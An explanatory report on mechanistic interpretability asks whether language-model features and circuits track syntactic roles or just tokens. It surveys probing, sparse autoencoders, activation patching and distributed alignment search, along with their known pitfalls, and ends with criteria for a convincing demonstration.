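# Whether transformer features and circuits respond to syntactic roles rather than individual tokens

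## What would it mean for part of a language model to respond to a syntactic role?

Large language models are neural networks that compute the probability of each possible next word in a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to work out which computations inside the network produce those probabilities. They have found many parts of language models that become active on particular grammatical elements, such as plural nouns or the subjects of sentences.

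Being the subject is a syntactic role, a relation between a word or phrase and the rest of its clause. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" is the main noun of the subject. The verb agrees with the subject, so "are" is correct even though the singular "cabinet" stands right beside it. A part of the model described as "active on subjects" may respond to the syntactic role, or it may respond to particular words, such as "keys", wherever they appear. Only a response to the role would count as grammar in the sense that interests linguists. This report uses "unit" for any such part, from a single neuron to a pattern spread over a whole layer.

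### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. A competent model should continue the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" with "are".

The model first splits the text into tokens. Common words usually get one token each, while rarer ones are split into several, not always at the boundaries a linguist would choose. In the vocabulary of Pythia-70M, a small open model, "uphold" is one token but "upholds" is two, "up" and "holds" (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*). We will assume that the example sentence has five tokens, one per word.

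Each token selects a vector, a list of numbers, from a table that the model acquired in training. This embedding starts the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers read from it and write to it. The sentence has five such streams, side by side. For the token at position $t$, layer $\ell$ does this:

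$$x_t^{\ell} = x_t^{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes three vectors from every stream: a query, a key and a value. (The "key" is a technical term and has nothing to do with the cabinet.) At position $t$ the head compares its query $q_t$ with the key $k_s$ of every position $s$ up to and including $t$. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head then adds up the values in those proportions:

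$$a_{ts} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s W_O$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a matrix that maps the result into the residual stream. A head at "cabinet" could put most of its weight on "keys" and copy the information that "keys" is plural. The condition $s \le t$ means that information moves only from left to right, so the stream at "keys" never receives anything from "cabinet".

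The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one stream at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function $g$ that suppresses most negative values, and adds a fixed vector of its own to the stream in proportion to the result:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w_u^{\text{in}})\, w_u^{\text{out}}$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron's input weights $w_u^{\text{in}}$ as a pattern detector and its output weights $w_u^{\text{out}}$ as what the neuron contributes when the pattern is present.

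After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at "cabinet" by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the model handles agreement correctly, "are" gets a higher probability than "is". Every component writes to the stream by addition, so the score for "are" can be split into a contribution from each head and each MLP. This makes it feasible to study which components led to a prediction.

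Solinsky and Pakhomov began their study with a hypothesis about how a model could produce subject-verb agreement. In their hypothesis, some vector marks "man" as singular in "The man I saw yesterday". An attention head at "yesterday" has a query that matches the key at "man", because both carry a mark for "subject of the verb". The head copies the singular mark to "yesterday", where it raises the scores of "is", "says" and "does" as the next word. The matching step therefore depends on a syntactic role. A head that matched on "noun" alone would also work on this sentence, where "man" is the only noun, but it could fail on "The keys to the cabinet", which has two.

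### Directions, learned features and circuits

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated properties of text, so it may be hard to find one that responds specifically to subjects. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network has more properties of text to represent than it has neurons, so each property is represented by a pattern over many neurons, and the patterns overlap.

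A model can represent more properties than its space has dimensions if their directions are allowed to overlap slightly. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $d$, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The overlaps seldom do much harm, because only a few properties matter for any one token. Another reason to think in directions is that the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing. One could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave identically.

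On this view an activation vector $x$ is roughly a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such a sum. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an encoder first computes an activation value for every item $i$ in a large dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \operatorname{ReLU}(w_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot x + b_i^{\text{enc}})$$

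ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a learned feature is either off or active to some positive degree. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the directions $d_i$ of the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The two $b$ terms are constants that the network learns along with the rest. Training minimises, on average over many tokens,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

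The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction quality and sparsity. Without the penalty on activity, a dictionary larger than the space it describes could copy $x$ number by number and reveal nothing. Solinsky and Pakhomov instead get sparsity by keeping the 32 most active features and setting the rest to zero.

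Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A response to grammatical subjects could be in the remaining variance, which is up to 35% of the total. The training objective also doesn't refer to grammar or to what the language model goes on to predict. A learned feature is a recurring pattern in the activations, and a separate experiment is needed to test whether the model uses it.

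*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as a network of features or components joined by weighted links, and defines a circuit as the sub-graph responsible for a particular behaviour. Its example is a pair of attention heads that continue repeated text. Suppose a passage contains the surname "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "D" again. One head has already recorded, in the stream at "urs", that the previous token was "D". At the second "D", another head matches that record and raises the score of "urs". This circuit needs no grammar, though a circuit for agreement might need some, depending on how it finds the noun.

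### Roles, preferences and frames

Linguists distinguish several notions that are easy to confuse when looking at a list of words that activate a unit.

Syntactic roles are relations such as subject and direct object. In "The dog chased the cat", "the dog" is the subject and "the cat" is the direct object. The role belongs to the whole phrase, such as "the keys to the cabinet", whose head is the noun "keys". A model can store information about a phrase only in the streams of individual tokens, so a "subject unit" might be active on the head noun, on every word of the phrase, or on a later word such as the verb.

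Thematic roles describe who does what in the event. The agent is the doer and the patient is the one acted on. Turning the sentence into the passive shows that these are different from syntactic roles:

| | "The dog chased the cat" | "The cat was chased by the dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the dog | the cat |
| Agent | the dog | the dog |
| Patient | the cat | the cat |

The event, agent and patient are the same in both sentences, but the subject has changed. A unit that activates on "dog" in the active sentence could be responding to the word's syntactic role or its semantic role.

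A verb's selectional preferences concern the meaning of its arguments. "Drink" prefers liquids as its objects, so "She drank the gravel" is odd but grammatical. Subcategorisation is also a property of the verb, but it concerns the grammatical type of the complement, whatever its meaning. "Hope" takes a clause, as in "She hoped that it would rain", but not a bare noun phrase, so "She hoped the rain" is ungrammatical even though the intended meaning is sensible. A unit that is active on "drink", "sip" and "swallow" might reflect their preference for liquid objects, their ability to take a noun phrase, or just their similar meanings.

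### Rival explanations for a unit that is active on "keys"

Suppose a researcher finds a unit that is active on "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are". At least five explanations fit, and they differ in where else the unit should be active.

| Explanation | What the unit responds to | Where else it would be active |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity | the token "keys" | "keys" in "She lost the keys" |
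| Word class | any plural noun | "dogs" in "He fed the dogs" |
| Position | the second word of a sentence | "winter" in "In winter they sleep" |
| Cue word | a word that directly follows "the" | "bridge" in "under the bridge" |
| Subject role | the head of a subject | "child" in "Yesterday a child slept" |

In ordinary English, subjects tend to come early in the sentence, they often follow "the", and some nouns are subjects far more often than others. In a random sample of text, a unit that responds to subjects will therefore often look like one that responds to early positions, to words after "the", or to particular nouns.

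A unit could also respond to a token only in a particular context or role. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to the token "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. Similarly, a unit could respond to "keys" only when "keys" is a subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov distinguish features for plural nouns from features for plural matrix subjects (subjects of the main clause). The second description combines a word class with a role, so showing that a feature responds to plural nouns is not enough to show that it responds to the subject role.

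Cues and roles are also difficult to separate, because a model, like a human reader, can identify roles only through cues such as word order, word forms and neighbouring words. A unit that responds to the subject role differs from one that responds to a cue word in that it keeps responding to the subject when any particular cue changes or disappears. Units can do this to different degrees. For example, a unit might respond to the subject in simple statements but not in questions or relative clauses.

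### Nothing before the first attention layer can depend on a role

The architecture alone rules out a response to syntactic role before the first attention layer, because only attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. Before that layer, the stream at "keys" contains the embedding of "keys", which is the same in every sentence. Some models also add a vector for the token's position, while Pythia introduces position later, inside the attention heads. A unit that reads the stream this early must therefore give "keys" the same value in "The keys to the cabinet are" as in "She lost the keys", apart from any effect of position. It can reflect the fact that "keys" is usually a plural noun, but it cannot distinguish the noun from the verb in "She keys in the code".

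Elhage and colleagues illustrate this limit with a transformer that has no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. It can at best learn how often each token follows each other token, for example that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". Given "The keys to the cabinet", it would predict "is" or "are" based on how often each follows "cabinet", and "keys" would have no influence.

Which MLP is the first to receive information about context depends on the model. In Gemma, a family of open models from Google, the MLP in each layer comes after the attention heads, so even first-layer neurons receive some context. In Pythia the two run in parallel on the same input, so Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the output of its first MLP depends only on the token embedding. They describe one learned feature from that MLP as apparently marking plural on subject nouns, and elsewhere as marking plural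 on nouns. Their argument implies that only the broader description can be right, because the feature must take the same value on "dogs" whether the dogs chase or get chased. They measured the feature's effect on verbs when it is on a subject, which doesn't show that it responds to subjects in particular.

The first attention layer is the earliest point at which a model could respond to a syntactic role, but it is probably too early for most roles. Its heads compare embeddings with each other, so they can only convey which other tokens are present, such as a "the" just before the word or a "to" somewhere to its left. Identifying "keys" rather than "cabinet" as the subject presumably takes further steps.

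Left-to-right processing also limits what a unit can respond to, at every layer. When the model processes "keys", it has seen only "The keys". The sentence might continue "The keys I left at home", where "keys" is the object of "left", so at that position a unit can register at most that "keys" is likely to be a subject. Thematic roles are even harder to identify. In "The keys were stolen", nothing up to and including "keys" indicates that the keys are the thing acted on. That evidence comes with "were stolen", so if the model represents the role anywhere, it does so in the residual stream of a later token, and a search that examines only the nouns can miss it. The role of an object that follows its verb, as in "She lost the keys", is easier to identify because the model has already processed "lost".

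### How a role and a word list can get the same label

Learned features come without names. Researchers usually name each one by collecting the passages in which it is most active and summarising what they have in common, a task they now mostly give to a language model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that this method is correlational because the label describes the contexts in which a feature appears, not how the model's computation would change if the feature were absent.

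The labels can mislead even when they are read only as descriptions of context. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of learned features, labels one feature "energetic social activities and atmospheres". *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports that this feature's strongest activation falls consistently on the single token "lively", in passages about debates, music and places. A feature that responds to one word could just as easily be mislabelled as responding to a syntactic role.

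A feature that responds to a syntactic role can also be mistaken for one that responds to a kind of token. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) lists the features active on "apples" in the sentence "I love apples but hate oranges completely", at the eighth layer of GPT-2. They include "plural nouns", "countable nouns" and a feature for tokens that end in "s". Each label is a hand-made summary of the five tokens on which the feature was most active. But "apples" is also the direct object of "love", and a feature that responded to direct objects could well have five plural nouns at the top of its list. Without the sentences those tokens came from, a reader couldn't tell that they were direct objects.

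Verbs raise the same problem. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, examines the features active on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* about growing grim around the mouth. One feature's automatic label describes physical actions that involve force or effort, which hardly fits. Grindrod suggests, from top examples such as "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", that the feature responds to verbs that take a body part as an argument. If so, it comes close to a selectional preference. But the feature could also respond to a list of verbs common in descriptions of bodies. The examples alone are not enough to tell which, and Grindrod does not test the suggested reading.

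One feature from Solinsky and Pakhomov's study could be badly mislabeled. It comes from Pythia's embedding table, before any attention, so it cannot respond to whether a word is a subject or an agent. It is most active on plural nouns for people, such as "men", "women" and "children", along with many occupations. Because words for people are very often subjects and agents, someone who saw only the top passages might reasonably label the feature "plural subjects" or "people doing things".

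Unlike a feature that responds to a list of words, a feature that responds to subjects should activate on a subject noun that was rare or absent in the training data, and should not activate on a familiar noun when it is an object.

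## How can a response to a role be told apart from a response to a word?

A researcher can test whether a unit responds to subjects by putting the same words into different roles and recording where the unit is active. The four sentences below swap "dogs" and "cat", first in the active voice and then in the passive. The table lists the nouns that should activate the unit under each explanation.

| The unit responds to | "The dogs chased the cat" | "The cat chased the dogs" | "The dogs were chased by the cat" | "The cat was chased by the dogs" |
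|---|---|---|---|---|
| the token "dogs" | dogs | dogs | dogs | dogs |
| plural nouns | dogs | dogs | dogs | dogs |
| nouns after "the" | both | both | both | both |
| the second word | dogs | cat | dogs | cat |
| subjects | dogs | cat | dogs | cat |
| agents | dogs | cat | cat | dogs |

The two active sentences distinguish a response to the token from a response to the subject. If the unit is still active on "dogs" in "The cat chased the dogs", it does not respond to subjects. The passive sentences distinguish subjects from agents, because in them the second noun does the chasing.

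Two pairs of rows are identical, so these sentences cannot be used to distinguish between the rows in each pair. Replacing "dogs" with "wolves" would show whether the unit responds to the token or to plural nouns. The rows for "the second word" and "subjects" agree because the subject is the second word in all four sentences. More sentences of the form "The X chased the Y" would not help, because the subject would still be the second word. The researcher has to change the template. "Yesterday the dogs chased the cat" moves the subject to third position, and "Near the cat the dogs slept" moves it to fifth and puts another noun before it.

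The row for agents needs a qualification, because only the later noun can reveal a response to agents. The model reads from left to right, so a unit has the same value on "dogs" in "The dogs chased the cat" and "The dogs were chased by the cat". A unit that responds to agents should be active on "cat" in the passive sentence and inactive on it in the active one. A unit that responds to any noun after "by the" would do the same, but only that unit should be active on "cat" in "The dogs slept by the cat", where "by" marks a location and the cat isn't doing anything to the dogs.

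### Probes and what they can memorise

To use the table, a researcher must already have a unit to test. For years the usual way to look for grammatical information was to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of a word from the model's activation vector. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and converts it into a probability, such as how likely the word is to be a subject. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) calls linear probes the dominant method for finding features in neural representations of language.

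A probe can reach high accuracy without detecting a role. If "dogs" is usually a subject in the training sentences, the probe can learn to label "dogs" as a subject wherever it appears. Testing on held-out words, which never appeared in the probe's training sentences, stops the probe from relying on a list of words, but the probe may still rely on what words mean. Similar words have similar embeddings, so a probe that has learned to label animals as subjects will also label "wolves" as a subject.

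Jabberwocky probing, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, goes further by replacing the content words with invented ones. In "The plinks grobbed the marn", an English speaker can identify "plinks" as the subject without knowing what a plink is. A probe that relies on meaning should fail on such sentences. But the model splits an invented word into familiar tokens, and the "s" of "plinks" still suggests a plural noun. Strange text may also disrupt the model's processing, so a failure on nonsense words is harder to interpret than a success.

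Control tasks, introduced by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, measure how much a probe can memorise. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, say A for "dogs" and "table" and B for "cat" and "river", and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If it reaches 95% on subjects and 93% on the arbitrary labels, its selectivity is only 2 percentage points, and the 95% is little evidence that the probe has detected grammar.

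Another control is to run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example using BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A simple probe could still predict to some extent whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The paper's title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

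Even a random network passes on some information about which tokens it received, so a probe can learn which of them tend to occur in favourable reviews. Likewise, a probe could find the "subjects" in a fixed template using a random transformer that receives position information. The paper recommends comparing every finding with results from randomised networks. Twenty such networks are enough for a statistical test at the usual 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

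The problem of many comparisons in the salmon example also applies to sparse autoencoders. In a dictionary with millions of features, some will match the "subjects" row of a four-sentence table by coincidence. A researcher who picks a feature because it fits one set of sentences therefore needs to test it on a different set.

Researchers also tried to address memorisation by limiting the probe's capacity or by reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the probing literature never settled how to balance accuracy and complexity. A more basic problem is that even a perfect probe can show only that an activation contains some information, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers now change the activations and observe the effect on the output. Probes are now mainly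 one way to find a direction, which researchers then test by intervention.

### Removing and replacing activations

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution. Setting an activation to zero may put the model in a state it never normally reaches, so researchers often use mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over many sentences. If the model then gets agreement wrong, the unit was necessary for agreement. A set of units is sufficient if the model still gets agreement right when all the other units are ablated.

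Ablation can miss units that matter. Some models have backup components that become active when another component fails, so the behaviour survives even though the removed unit normally produces it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested the sufficiency and necessity of learned features in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". To test sufficiency, they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. To test necessity, they removed the reconstructions, kept what the autoencoder had failed to capture, and added back an average. They also tried to edit the model's representation of individual facts about the prompt, such as which name came first, by adding and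 removing features. The autoencoders had interpretable features for the task, but these gave less control over the output than features computed from labelled examples. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature plays the corresponding part in the computation.

Necessity and sufficiency also don't settle what a unit represents. A unit that stores the word "keys" could be necessary for choosing "are", just like a unit that stores "plural subject". Activation patching is more informative because it replaces an activation with a specific alternative. The researcher

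1. runs the model on a source sentence and saves the activation of one unit;
2. runs it on a base sentence, with the saved activation in place of the unit's own;
3. measures how far the prediction moves towards the one that suits the source.

The choice of sentences determines what patching can show. For example, a researcher could patch a unit at the last token, using "The keys to the cabinet" as the base and "The key to the cabinets" as the source. If the unit stores the number of the subject, the patch replaces plural with singular and makes "is" more likely. If it stores the number of the nearest noun, the patch replaces singular with plural and makes "are" more likely. If it only registers that the sentence contains a plural noun, the patch changes nothing, because the unit has the same value in both sentences.

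With "The key to the cabinet" as the source, the patch would distinguish fewer explanations. The nearest noun is the same in base and source, so patching a unit that stores that noun's number would have no effect. But patching a unit that registers any plural noun would now favour "is", as would patching a unit that stores the subject's number. In both sources the subject is also the second word of the sentence, so separating subject from position again requires a different template.

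### Searching for the direction to patch

The property of interest may lie along a direction that doesn't coincide with any neuron or attention head. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find that direction. In its simplest form it patches along one unit vector $a$, meaning a vector of length one:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) \cdot a\big)\, a$$

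The dot product measures how far apart the two activations are along $a$. The formula moves the base activation along $a$ by that amount and doesn't change its components at right angles to $a$.

Consider a model with only two dimensions, where $h_{\text{base}} = (1, 2)$, $h_{\text{source}} = (6, 2)$ and $a = (0.6, 0.8)$. The difference between source and base is $(5, 0)$, and its dot product with $a$ is $5 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 3$. So

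$$h_{\text{patched}} = (1, 2) + 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 4.4)$$

The base activation was 2.2 along $a$, and the source activation was 5.2. The patched activation is also 5.2 along $a$, and it keeps the base's value of 0.4 along the perpendicular direction, $(-0.8, 0.6)$. But its second coordinate is now 4.4, although it was 2 in both sentences. The patch has produced a combination of coordinates that neither sentence produced, which will matter for the objections to DAS.

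To find $a$, DAS starts with a random direction and patches many pairs of sentences, adjusting $a$ to make the source's answer more probable. The language model's weights stay fixed. More general versions rotate the whole space and swap several dimensions at once. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes Boundless DAS, in which training also determines how many dimensions to swap. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of test cases in which the patched model gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. The pronoun paper takes a high score to mean that the model implements the hypothesis. Several studies below dispute this.

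### How DAS compares with other methods

CausalGym is a benchmark for comparing methods of finding such directions. It has 29 tasks on English grammar, 28 of them adapted from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of tests for language models. SyntaxGym had fewer than 50 items per test, so Arora and colleagues turned the items into templates and recombined the parts to make more. In a typical pair, "The author near the senators" calls for "is" and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". Both sentences in a pair are grammatical, and they differ only in the property under study.

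They trained each direction on 400 pairs and tested it on 100 others, in every layer of the residual stream and at several places in the sentence. The score is a log odds-ratio. Suppose "is" starts out four times as likely as "are", and after the patch "are" is five times as likely as "is". The odds have changed by a factor of 20, so the score is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. A score of zero means the patch had no effect on the odds. The overall score for each task is the score at the best place in each layer, averaged over layers.

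As a control, the researchers replaced the correct answers with arbitrary words. In the task on gender agreement, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". The model has no reason to continue sentences about men with "dog" and sentences about women with "give". A method that can nevertheless produce this pattern is changing the model's behaviour without finding a mechanism that the model already had. Subtracting the score on this control from the score on the real task gives the method's selectivity. For Pythia-6.9B, the largest model in the study, the averages over all tasks were:

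| Method | How it chooses the direction | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | makes the source's answer most probable after patching | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | best separates the two kinds of sentence | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | joins the average activations of the two kinds | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | joins the centres of two clusters found without labels | 1.87 | 1.54 |
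| Principal component | follows the greatest variation in the activations | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | adjusts the difference in means for the spread within each kind | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | none | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but most of its advantage disappears after the subtraction. It is still slightly more selective than the linear probe in the three smallest models, which have up to 70 million parameters, but the probe is more selective in all the larger ones. Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's lead to its access to the model's outputs during training. DAS even found effects in a model that still had its initial random weights and so could not have learned any grammar.

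CausalGym compares methods, and its templates limit what it can show about roles. In the template that produces "The author near the senators", the subject is always the second word. A direction that encodes the grammatical number of the second word would therefore score as well as one that encodes the number of the subject. The 100 test pairs come from the same template, so they would not reveal the difference.

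### The interpretability illusion

A trained direction may create the effect that it appears to discover. In an earlier paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion and gave an example small enough to work through by hand. A network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden activations $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x$$

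The network copies its input, and the copy passes through $h_3$. The activation $h_1$ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The activation $h_2$ is connected to the output but is always zero.

We now patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $a = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$. The base activation is $(1, 0, 1)$ and the source is $(5, 0, 5)$. By the DAS formula, the patched activation is $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $0 + 4 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for $x = 5$, even though the patch did not change $h_3$, which normally carries the signal. Instead, the patch used the difference in the disconnected $h_1$ to activate the dormant $h_2$.

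They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John. Earlier work had located a signal for which name comes first and found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. DAS still found a direction in that MLP that seemed to carry the signal. The table compares this direction with one that DAS found in the residual stream after the same layer. The percentages are the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, so values above 100% mean the preference reversed.

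| What the patch replaces | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a component that does not affect later layers directly, and replacing the whole activation doesn't help at all. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, since every update to a token passes through it. They expect illusory directions in most MLPs that lie between two components that pass information through the stream. If so, an MLP between the heads that identify the subject and the heads that determine the verb's form could appear to store the subject's number without contributing to agreement.

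Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test for illusions to $h_3$, the activation that everyone agrees carries the signal in the small network. Part of the $h_3$ direction also lies among the combinations that the output ignores, because $h_2$ and $h_3$ can change in ways that cancel out. With this part removed, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer as well. In their view, such directions are facts about the network's geometry, and a good method should be able to find them.

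They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The percentage in the table can be misleading, because lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50% even though the model still predicts the same name. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a consistent 50% shift from one of them is substantial even if it rarely changes the answer.

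The reply seems right that, on the toy network, failing the test does not prove that a direction is spurious. But Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. This result is harder to explain, because such a direction can't be evidence of something that the MLP learned. Both groups got much better results in the residual stream, and both insist on testing with examples that were not used to train DAS.

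A related problem is that patching can produce unnatural activations. In the two-dimensional example above, the patched activation had a second coordinate of 4.4 although both sentences had 2. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods, including DAS, produce activations outside the model's normal range. This is harmless if the difference does not affect the later layers, but if the unusual activation triggers a normally inactive pathway, the output may support the hypothesis for the wrong reason. Their partial remedy is to penalise unusual activations while training the direction. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, this made the patched activations more natural without reducing accuracy.

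### When the search is too flexible

DAS assumes that the model encodes a property along straight directions. If it doesn't, one could allow the search to use curved, non-linear maps as well. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map, one can match any neural network to any algorithm. Their theorem assumes that

- the possible inputs are countable, as sentences are;
- no layer loses information about the input;
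- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons to arrange in the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network gives the correct answers on the task.

Roughly, the activation still contains the whole input, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm itself and then pick an activation that produces the desired output. The researcher then credits the model with a computation that the map performed. This problem is called the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss what the model encodes non-linearly, but with unrestricted maps they will find any algorithm in any model.

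The problem also arises in practice. "The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" used non-linear maps to align Pythia models with a simple algorithm for the indirect object task, and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. Non-linear maps could also align the algorithm with two small trained models that had not learned the task, though less accurately. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

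One way to address this is to test the map on words that were absent from its training data. When Sutter and colleagues did this with names and a non-linear map, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that a map trained on some of them will work on others. Success on new words is therefore informative even when the map is flexible.

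Researchers could also use only linear maps until they have a reason not to. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. This makes linearity a reasonable working assumption for grammar but doesn't guarantee that a linear direction is genuine.

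Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* how a linear direction can be spurious too. They start with a thought experiment in which they add one neuron to a normal English model. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. They then choose a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Patching along it from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" can change "is" to "are". This makes it look as though the model uses gender to choose the verb's number, although it never does.

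The direction combines one part that distinguishes the inputs with another that controls the output, and only the patch connects them. Unlike in the example by Makelov and colleagues, the model normally uses the part that controls the output. The team found such parasite features in two tasks, agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a high score under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

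Testing on new words would not reveal that the direction in the thought experiment is spurious, because the extra neuron also marks the gender of unfamiliar nouns. The same could happen with syntactic roles. Suppose one part of a direction detects that the second word is plural, and the other part makes a plural verb more likely. This direction would seem to represent plural subjects for any number of unseen nouns, as long as the subject was always the second word. It should fail on "Near the cats the dog", where the subject comes later and differs in number from the noun before it. Testing claims about roles therefore requires new constructions at least as much as new words.

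### What a convincing demonstration must include

A study that claims to have found a unit for a syntactic role should meet the following conditions. Most require only new sentences or a second run of the same analysis.

1. It names the rival explanations in advance and includes sentences on which they make different predictions. For subjects, these are at least the token, the word class, the position, neighbouring words and the thematic role.
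2. The same words occur in and out of the role, and the role occurs in several positions and constructions.
3. The unit passes on words and sentence templates that played no part in finding it, including words that rarely fill the role.
4. The same method, applied to arbitrary labels and to a network with random weights, gives clearly weaker results.
5. Patching changes the output in the direction that the role predicts, in sentences where a nearby noun would predict the opposite. Removing the unit damages the behaviour, or the study identifies the backup that takes over.
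6. The patched activations stay close to the model's normal range.
7. The study shows which earlier components write the signal and which later ones read it when nobody is intervening. Makelov and colleagues did this for their direction in the residual stream, which receives its signal from attention heads that earlier work had already identified.
8. It reports how many units the researchers searched and how much the result varies between training runs.

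## How much of what learned features and neurons respond to is just the current token?

Many learned features respond mainly to particular tokens, which is unsurprising given the architecture. The residual stream at "keys" starts as the embedding of "keys", and every later layer only adds to it. Unless a layer cancels the embedding, it stays in the stream to the end, and any unit that reads the stream can respond to it.

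In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) measured how much of an activation depends on nearby tokens. They gave GPT-2 Small only the last few tokens of a text and compared the resulting activations with those for the whole text. Three tokens were generally enough for a close match, even in deep layers.

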